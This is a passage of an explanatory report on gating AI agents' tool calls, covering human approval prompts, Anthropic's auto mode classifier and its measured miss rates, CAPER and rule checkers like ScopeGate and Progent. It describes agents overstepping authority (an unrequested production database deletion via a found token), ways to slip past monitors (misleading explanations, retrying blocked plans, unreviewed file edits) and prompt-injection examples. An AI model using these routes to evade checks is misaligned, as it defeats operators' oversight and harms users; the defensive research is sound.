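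### Whether better models will make checks redundant

Checks on individual actions may matter less as models improve. The best models do far better than the worst on ToolPrivBench, and in AgentBoundary Claude Opus 4.8 acted safely on all but 0.1% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks. A capable model can also use context that nobody has written into a rule, such as an earlier remark in the conversation that the customer had moved banks. Shops let experienced employees issue refunds without a second signature, and they might eventually treat a model with a long record of good judgement the same way.

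Developers can also train models for restraint. Yang, Bu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to try narrow tools first and use broader ones only as a last resort. This cut its rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) extends the idea to whole sequences of commands, because the authority a command uses depends on its arguments and the state of the computer. The training cut a small model's excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model still completed nearly all of its tasks.

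More capable models don't necessarily show more restraint. In AgentBoundary, larger models didn't consistently score better on either the permitted or the forbidden tasks. Qwen3.5-397B is almost 15 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B, but it completed fewer of the risky-looking authorised tasks (23.7% against 37.1%) and acted safely on fewer of the routine-looking unauthorised ones (87.2% against 97.4%). The smaller model is also newer, so later training may matter more than size. In DelegationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the scenarios where most of the students would have stopped, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. The students are a small and unusual group, so some of those choices may be defensible, but the comparison gives no sign that stronger models are better at judging when to stop.

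Even a very low error rate may not be low enough. Suppose an agent gets 10,000 requests a year in which the routine-looking action is unauthorised, and it acts safely in 99.9% of them. It would still take ten unauthorised actions. A shop could tolerate ten wrong refunds of 40 dollars, but no company could tolerate losing ten production databases. Many customers also run the same model, so a situation that causes an error once may cause it wherever it comes up, whereas a careless employee makes mistakes in only one company. Better models could make checks redundant first for actions that do little harm and are easy to undo, and only much later, if at all, for actions like the deletion at PocketOS.

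## Checking each action by asking a person or a second model

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the model's judgement can have a person or a second model review each action before it runs. The user is the obvious reviewer because they know what they wanted. An employee who requested a 40-dollar refund can quickly notice that the approval prompt shows 400 dollars. But most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from coding agents, where the user usually has to judge a line of computer commands, which is much harder.

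### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in every thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of the prompts.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these. Some presumably reject a plan because it doesn't do what they wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it suggests that they read plans and are willing to reject them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission prompt covers one step and may contain options the user would have to look up.

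Anthropic also tested people's attention to prompts directly, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second model, called a classifier, decides in place of the user whether to allow or block each action.

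The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both stopped and the number that both allowed follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
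| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed, so also sending every action to a tired person would add very little. Someone asked only about a few doubtful actions might do better, but the study didn't test that.

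The testers' performance also fell during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, known as approval fatigue, can't be the main explanation for the testers' poor results, because they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands or didn't think they mattered. Cutting the number of prompts would help, but on these figures people would still approve most dangerous commands.

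Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving a command. They could have correctly assumed that no command in a test environment would do real harm. Developers who could lose their own production database would presumably refuse more often. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and real commands are rarely as clearly dangerous as the ones in the study.

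Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer refused in the study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't report how many different commands were tested. If there were only a few, the classifier's 937 blocks are largely repeats of the same decisions, and the 1,053 trials are weaker evidence about the classifier than they appear. The gap between 14% and 89% is wide enough that a classifier is very probably better at stopping obviously dangerous commands than a person who clicks approve out of habit. But 14% is a poor estimate of how often a careful engineer would stop a dangerous command.

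### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting in March 2026 as an option between approving every action and turning off the prompts. The company's engineering post on the design, dated 25 March, explains which actions the classifier reviews.

Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a bug and tidy up afterwards. Claude first reads some files and searches them for text. Auto mode runs these actions without review because the tools involved are on a built-in list of tools that can't change anything. The developer's stored allow rules also apply at this point, except the broadest ones.

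Claude then edits a source file. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because Anthropic didn't want to delay routine coding and expects developers to be able to review the changes in version control.

Finally, Claude proposes a command that deletes branches on the shared server. The command goes to the classifier, which also checks web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and attempts to start subagents (further agents that take on part of the work).

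The classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in up to two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no, without any reasoning, under an instruction to err toward blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, it gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action runs. The first stage is fast because the output is short. The second takes less computation than it otherwise would because the system can reuse most of its processing of the input from the first stage.

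The classifier's instructions treat what the user asked for as authorised, and anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, the developer's request to tidy up doesn't authorise deleting branches on the shared server, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. More than twenty other rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging, or searching for usable credentials. A few exceptions permit routine steps, such as installing packages the project already lists. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services.

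The classifier is also meant to judge what a command does, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script's contents.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's other text and the tool results.

It removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier. For example, an agent about to delete a branch may write, convincingly but wrongly, that the user implicitly approved the deletion or that the branch is definitely its own.

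Removing tool results from the classifier's input protects it from prompt injection. If a file contains a planted instruction to send secrets to a web address, the classifier never receives the file. It can still detect the problem from the tool call, which shows that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user never mentioned. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

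Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. Given tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named a job, the agent may have found the ID by looking up the user's jobs or made it up. The classifier would have the same problem with the refund agent whenever the correct amount appears only in the order record, because that record is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see.

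Subagents need an extra check because a subagent receives its instructions from the first agent, in the place where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does in response looks authorised. Auto mode reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the real user's words are still available. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

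### What the error rates mean in practice

A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured both rates in March.

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, from 1,000 invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
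| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases. With so small a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The interval accounts only for chance, and the sample has other weaknesses. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to choose between designs, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it would on new cases.

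In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't authorise a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

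To see what these rates mean together, take 10,000 tool calls of which 10 are dangerous. Auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 and let 2 run. It would also block 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40 harmless calls. About five in every six blocks would therefore be false alarms. Using only the first stage would stop roughly one more dangerous call, but it would also block about 810 more harmless ones, which explains why Anthropic added the second. (The 10 is only an assumption.)

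False alarms also make the number of blocks a poor measure of whether a classifier is useful. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are or what the classifier blocked, we can't conclude much from the figure.

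A false alarm usually does little harm, because auto mode returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The weakness is that an agent can also retry a dangerous plan, and may reach the same outcome with a different command that passes. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since similar commands tend to get the same verdict.

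Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched their prompts off and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The August study suggests that few people review every action that carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible only if they read those prompts far more closely than the testers read theirs.

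### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits weren't. They wrote 128 prompts about cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting code branches and stored files. In one, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also holds jobs with similar names that must not be cancelled.

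Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes in these tasks, and 142 of them affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The 81% is a share of unauthorised changes, so auto mode may have failed in a different share of the scenarios.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files. Auto mode exempts such edits from review, and they account for 51 of the 115 misses. In many real systems, an edited configuration takes effect only after another command applies it, and the classifier would review that command. But if a live service reads the file directly, the edit alone does the damage.

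Even among the changes the classifier did review, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%). It also blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%), so making it stricter wouldn't have solved the problem. The choice of tasks probably explains these error rates. Anthropic's cases had stood out enough for an employee to refuse or flag them, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling these targets apart often requires knowing who owns a job, which the agent learns from tool results that the classifier doesn't receive.

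The classifier seemed to respond partly to how sweeping a command looked. It flagged commands that named many targets more often than precise commands aimed at one wrong target, although Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains some of this pattern.

The scoring is sometimes strict. In the broadest version of the requests, the user asks about "the stale jobs" without saying "my", but the test still counts only the user's own jobs as authorised. Some people would read that request differently. A Claude model did the labelling, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

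Both miss rates can be accurate because they cover different kinds of actions. The 17% applies to overreach that somebody noticed during ordinary work, and the 70% to cases chosen because they are hard to judge. Nobody has published how often the hard cases arise in practice. Anthropic's launch post had warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier lacked context about the environment, and the test with the 70% miss rate combined both conditions.

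Auto mode still helped a little overall, raising the share of tasks Claude completed safely from 29.7% with no approval step to 32.8%. Most of the improvement came from service restarts, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues didn't have people review the same actions, so it's unclear whether a person would have done better, though an attentive user might recognise a colleague's job by its name.

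### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm about as bad as deleting rows from a production database, or worse. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

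This supports the tester study with data from people doing their own work. But users chose which mode to run, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be misleadingly low. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

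Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. In a two-week pilot, it inserted invented harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

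Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the result on the separate set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Neither rate is an estimate of how often auto mode will miss a dangerous action in normal work, because these attacks were more malicious than anything an agent is likely to attempt unprompted.

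Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so this test measures the models' own resistance to prompt injection more than the classifier's effect.

The results for OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automatic reviewer, are more informative on this point. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was more than two thirds lower with the reviewer (5.83%) than with full access (19.03%). Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

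Some of Anthropic's later changes give the classifier context it lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository. Before an upload, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The harness gathers this information itself, so the classifier gets this context without reading the agent's account of it. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks.

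More people now depend on these decisions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The published safety data covers only Claude Code.

### What auto mode leaves open

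An independent test from September gives some idea of how the classifier handles other kinds of work. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 97 office tasks, including banking, travel and messaging. For each task, they drew up calls that the task didn't need, rather than waiting to see which calls an agent made, and recorded whether five defences would allow them. They gave more weight to calls that could do more harm. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent needs to update that payment, but not to redirect a different regular payment to a stranger.

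Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, while the other four defences, all research systems, allowed between 8% and 13%. A simple list of permitted tools for each task, with no limits on their arguments, allowed 36%. Giving even more weight to the most harmful calls barely changed auto mode's score, so harmless extra reads don't explain the result.

But auto mode interfered much less with the agent's proper work than most of the other systems. It lowered task completion by 3.4 percentage points, whereas one of the research systems lowered it by 35 points using the same model to make decisions. Another research system, which wrote rules for each task, did not reduce task completion and still left far less access open than auto mode, so on these tasks at least, tighter restrictions did not always mean fewer completed tasks.

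Auto mode was built to block only calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, not every unnecessary call. Sharma and colleagues also had to test it artificially, by telling the agent in its system prompt to propose each call and presenting the calls without the earlier steps of the task. The agent didn't always comply, so auto mode was tested on fewer calls than the other defences. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

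That last result follows from the design, because auto mode treats the user's messages as the source of authorisation. This design may also be a weakness. If a user pastes a customer's email into the conversation, the customer's words become part of the text that the classifier checks for authorisation.

Like other language models, the classifier doesn't always make the same decision twice. Two runs of auto mode on identical input agreed on about 95% to 96% of the calls.

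### What the text of a command leaves out

A user or a classifier reviewing a command may be unable to tell from its text what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. The approval prompt would look the same whether the command removes only files that it can rebuild or deletes the source code and its history.

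A system called CAPER runs each command before anyone approves it. CAPER saves a snapshot of a sandbox, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files changed and which outside addresses the command tried to reach. A second model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. CAPER keeps the changes if the second model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model refused.

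Wu, Chen and colleagues compared CAPER with auto mode and five other systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, which includes 102 dangerous tasks where the user asks the agent to run a tool that covertly deletes or overwrites a file. Each dangerous task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

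| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's models, so these results can't be expected to match what a Claude Code user would see. The runs without approval also used a different harness from auto mode, which could account for some of the difference between the first two rows. Auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code are easier to compare because only the approval step changed.

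Better judgement can't fully make up for missing information, because a dangerous command and its harmless twin look identical until one of them runs. When CAPER's reviewing model received the full conversation but no report of the command's effects, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects cut harm further, to 3.9%, but didn't reduce the false alarms. When it received the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

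CAPER adds about half a second to each command it allows and little to the cost of review. However, it was tested only once on each task, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about it. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it ran outside it, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless.

CAPER also can't undo anything outside the sandbox, so it disconnects the network, which restricts it mostly to actions on local files. It can't test a refund, for example, because that would mean sending the money. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database was a request to Railway. CAPER would have blocked the request and reported an attempt to contact Railway, but it couldn't have shown the reviewing model that the volume held live data.

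## Checking each action against fixed rules

A reviewing model can give different verdicts on the same call, and a person may approve a call without reading it. A fixed rule avoids both problems because ordinary code compares the call with limits written in advance. But somebody has to think of each limit and express it in values the code can check.

### From a proposed call to a decision

When the model proposes the 400-dollar refund, the policy enforcement point holds the call and sends its details to the policy decision point. These include the tool's name, its arguments and facts that don't come from the model, such as which employee has logged in. The decision point finds the rules for `issue_refund`, inserts the call's values and tests each condition. It returns "allow" or "deny", usually with a reason, and the enforcement point runs the tool or discards the call. Some systems can also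 refer the call to a person.

The system should also record the call, the decision and the version of the rules, so that an investigator can later find out why a payment went through. The system in *Faramesh* puts every call into a standard form, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. It then records the policy version and fingerprints of the call and the system's state. Anyone who repeats the decision with the same inputs should get the same answer.

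Operators can evaluate rules with existing policy engines such as OPA and Cedar instead of writing their own decision software. However, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that these engines don't define how to intercept an agent's calls. Somebody still has to build the enforcement point and make sure every call reaches it.

### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate, the rule checker that Mellafe Zuvic tested against LangChain's default path, is simple enough to show almost in full:

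```
decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.tool is not in policy: deny
    rule = policy[call.tool]
    for each argument with a list of permitted values:
        if the call's value is not on the list: deny
    if the tool moves money:
        if the amount is not a finite number
           from 0 to rule.ceiling: deny
    if the tool requires a repeat key
       and context has none: deny
    allow
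on any error: deny
```

Suppose the shop's policy lists its customers' accounts, sets a 100-dollar limit and requires a repeat key. The 400-dollar refund passes the first stage because `issue_refund` is in the policy. A tool that the agent discovered on a newly connected server would fail this stage.

The second stage checks whether the destination account is on the list. If the account belongs to a stranger, ScopeGate blocks the call. If it belongs to another of the shop's customers, the call continues to the third stage, where ScopeGate blocks it because 400 exceeds the ceiling.

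An early version of ScopeGate's money check tested only whether the amount was above the ceiling. It let through NaN, the special value software uses for "not a number", because testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake through testing, and the current version requires a finite number within the allowed range.

The fourth stage deals with repeats. A repeat key, or idempotency key, labels one intended payment so that a service can recognise a second request for it. ScopeGate checks only that the trusted context contains a key, without comparing it with earlier ones. If the harness created a new key for every call, an agent stuck in a loop could issue the same 40-dollar refund ten times. *Faramesh* describes a stronger check that recognises repeated calls by their fingerprints. In its test, a million copies of one request produced no double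 execution. With such a check, the shop would need to include an order number in each call, or two genuine 40-dollar refunds to one customer would look like a repeat.

In the last stage, default denial, ScopeGate blocks any call that has not passed every check. This covers unlisted tools and errors, but not arguments that the developer left unrestricted. If a developer sets a maximum amount but forgets to list the permitted accounts, ScopeGate accepts any account.

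Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 calls to evade the rules, using tricks such as lookalike letters, invisible characters and misspelled tool names. ScopeGate refused all 48. He then had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate payment scenario, another model attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials and failed each time. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test.

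These are small tests by the system's own author, who says they don't prove that nobody can get past it. The ten harmless calls are especially weak evidence, because a random ten would all pass about 6% of the time even if ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of a shop's legitimate calls. The attack results mainly confirm that the code applies its rules correctly, which is worth knowing after the NaN mistake, but they don't measure how good a shop's rules would be. Mellafe Zuvic gives no figure for how long the check takes.

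### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a more flexible way to write rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, which can include comparisons, lists and text patterns. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, an agent has to summarise a user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Progent's rules let it read 20 emails and send Slack messages only to `alice`. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. When the agent tries to comply, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows `send_email`, and returns the reason to the agent. The agent then posts the summary.

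A language model can write Progent's rules from the user's request and propose changes as the work proceeds. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules may remove permissions, but they may add them only with approval, either from a person or through a setting the user has chosen. In one set of tests, 6% of changes were additions.

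Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, which suggests that Progent rarely blocked a call they needed. However, the paper doesn't report how often Progent wrongly denied calls or how much time it added.

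In these tests, a model wrote the task-specific rules and the system approved every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depend partly on how well the model wrote the rules. Hand-written rules cut successful attacks on ASB to zero, although their writers presumably knew what the attacks looked like. A simpler defence that only removed tools the task didn't need stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered with more legitimate work. This supports checking the arguments as well as the tool's name.

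### Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* presents Open Agent Passport, which divides a policy into two parts. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and its limits, such as the most it may spend in one transaction. A policy pack contains the rules for one type of action. Before each tool call, the harness asks the policy engine for a decision. The engine checks that the passport is valid and covers the action, tests the rules in the pack, and signs a record of the result. The signature makes later tampering with the record detectable, but it doesn't show that the rules were good.

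The evaluation was a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did. The paper describes that policy as giving the agent "zero capabilities" and a limit of 0 dollars, so no transfer could have gone through. Elsewhere it says the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients, which is hard to reconcile with this. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't lift a ban, but not how well the system separates legitimate transfers from unauthorised ones when some must be allowed. The paper also doesn't report how often legitimate calls were refused.

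The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time to the company's server. Running the check locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because it meant starting a separate Python process. The author founded the company that runs the system.

### AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to a Model Context Protocol server's own code. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's access. AgentBound gives each server a manifest of the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, similar to an Android app's list of permissions. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything not listed.

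This can stop harm that a check on the tool call would miss. In one example, a server offers ordinary map searches, but its code secretly builds a different web address and sends its requests there. The tool call looks harmless, but a manifest that permits only Google's address would block the connection.

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically from the servers' source code and sent 96 to the developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. An incorrect manifest could give a server too much access or stop it from working. In tests on several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. It would do little to prevent the wrong refund, because a refund server has to contact the payment service and the manifest would allow that connection whatever the refund amount.

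| System | What the rules cover | Main test result | Added time | Evidence on wrongly blocked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Tools, argument values and amounts | Refused 48 written attacks and 29 by a model | Not reported | Allowed all 10 harmless calls |
| Progent | Tools and conditions on arguments | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Not reported | Task completion about the same |
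| Open Agent Passport | Types of action, with limits | None of 879 attempts succeeded under the strictest policy | 53 ms median | Not reported |
| AgentBound | A server's access to files, networks and secrets | Blocked most threats from several malicious servers | 0.6 ms on average | Developers who replied judged 80.9% of manifests correct |

The times come from different machines and different kinds of check, so they can't be used to rank the systems. *Before the Tool Call* estimates that an agent's tool calls typically take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds, so none of these checking times is a serious obstacle.

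### Inside the application, in a proxy or at a gateway

A shop could place the same rules inside its support application, in a separate proxy program on the same machine, or at a central gateway that serves all the shop's agents. Mellafe Zuvic describes all three placements for ScopeGate but tested only the first.

A check inside the application can use everything the application has, including the employee's request and the open order. But every application needs its own copy, and a developer can forget to connect it. A proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but it receives only the calls that leave the agent's program. Progent comes in both forms, and Shi, He and colleagues warn that its proxy can't protect tools built into the agent.

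With a gateway, the shop could change the refund ceiling for every agent at once and keep all the records in one place. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends gateways for this kind of central control. But a gateway has less context than the application unless the application passes it on.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway in front of the email service receives only a valid credential and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the harness can establish that the user only wanted a summary, but it can't stop an email that the agent sends by another route.

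They therefore recommend several checks. In the refund example, a shop could enforce a 100-dollar limit at the gateway, where it applies to every agent, because checking the limit requires no context. The shop should compare the refund with the customer's order in the application, which has the order.

### Routes that avoid the check

Wherever the check is placed, it works only if the agent has no other way to take the action. Suppose the shop puts ScopeGate in front of `issue_refund`, but the agent can also run commands and read a file that contains the payment key. The agent can then send its own request to the payment service without going through ScopeGate. The PocketOS agent did something similar with the token it had found.

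One remedy is to give the payment key only to the enforcement point. Another is to make each tool refuse any call without a signed permit. In *Faramesh*, each permit is valid only for one exact call, so an agent can't reuse it with a new amount. In the developer's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. As written, this result conflicts with the 99.87% "coverage" the paper reports during its bypass tests, because by its own definition the missing 0.13% would be actions that ran without a permit. The paper attributes the shortfall to deliberate test requests, so it may have counted refused attempts as actions.

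A general shell tool is the hardest to cover. A rule can check the amount and account in a call to `issue_refund`, but a shell tool has only one argument, the text of a command. The amount might be in a script that the command runs or in a variable set later. Allowing only a few exact commands is safer, but it removes much of the reason for giving the agent a shell. According to *Before the Tool Call*, NVIDIA warns in its security guidance that an application can no longer track what happens once a command has started another program. NVIDIA recommends fully virtualised environments and a fresh confirmation from the user before each dangerous action.

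A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the agent wrote the command. But it can't enforce a spending limit. If an agent with a limit of 100 dollars charges 500, a sandbox that permits connections to the payment service will let the charge through. The shop would do better to keep the payment key and the payment service out of the sandbox's reach, and to offer refunds only through the named tool. A coding agent that has to deploy real software is harder to confine this way.

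### A wrong refund within the limits

The main objection to fixed rules is that they set a permitted range but don't include the purpose of the action. Suppose the employee asks for a 40-dollar refund to a customer on the list, and the agent proposes 90 dollars. All five stages of ScopeGate would pass the 90-dollar refund. The refund pack in Open Agent Passport would probably pass it too. It checks the currency, whether the amount is within a limit, and whether the reason code is on a list, but it doesn't check the order or what the employee asked for.

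The developers of these systems largely accept this. Bühler and colleagues call it the "semantic gap", and *Faramesh* explicitly doesn't address whether the agent's intention is correct. Shi, He and colleagues removed two attacks from AgentDojo that steer the agent towards the wrong hotel, because the user did ask for a hotel booking and the attacker's choice is also legitimate. Excluding them is reasonable for their system, but it means the 1.0% doesn't cover wrong actions that look like the right one.

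Lowering the limit on each call would also block genuine refunds, and such a limit does not cap the total. A hundred wrong refunds of 90 dollars would cost 9,000 dollars. Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, although draft rules for it would keep a running total.

Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current. New customers, currencies and suppliers require changes to the lists, and a new version of a tool may add an argument that no rule covers. Some conditions are also difficult to express. *Before the Tool Call* gives the example of allowing a payment only if a manager has approved it, the account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below a 30-day average. The paper's simple rule format can't express this without an extension.

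*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on similar grounds, because its guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and people may make mistakes in them. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to report how much effort it takes to write the rules, alongside security and false denials. The papers on ScopeGate, Progent and Open Agent Passport give no figure for that effort.

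Developers have found ways to reduce the work of writing rules. Open Agent Passport comes with 21 ready-made policy packs, and AgentBound can generate its manifests from code. A shop could also start with rules for the few tools that move money or delete data, and many shops could reuse the refund limits they already have for staff.

A rule can be useful without capturing the purpose, and this is the better reply to the main objection. A ceiling of 100 dollars does not make the agent's refunds correct, but it caps the loss from each mistake, including mistakes that nobody foresaw. Mellafe Zuvic claims only this for ScopeGate, which he describes as containment and not a cure. Rules can also reduce successful attacks on a careful model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent on AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

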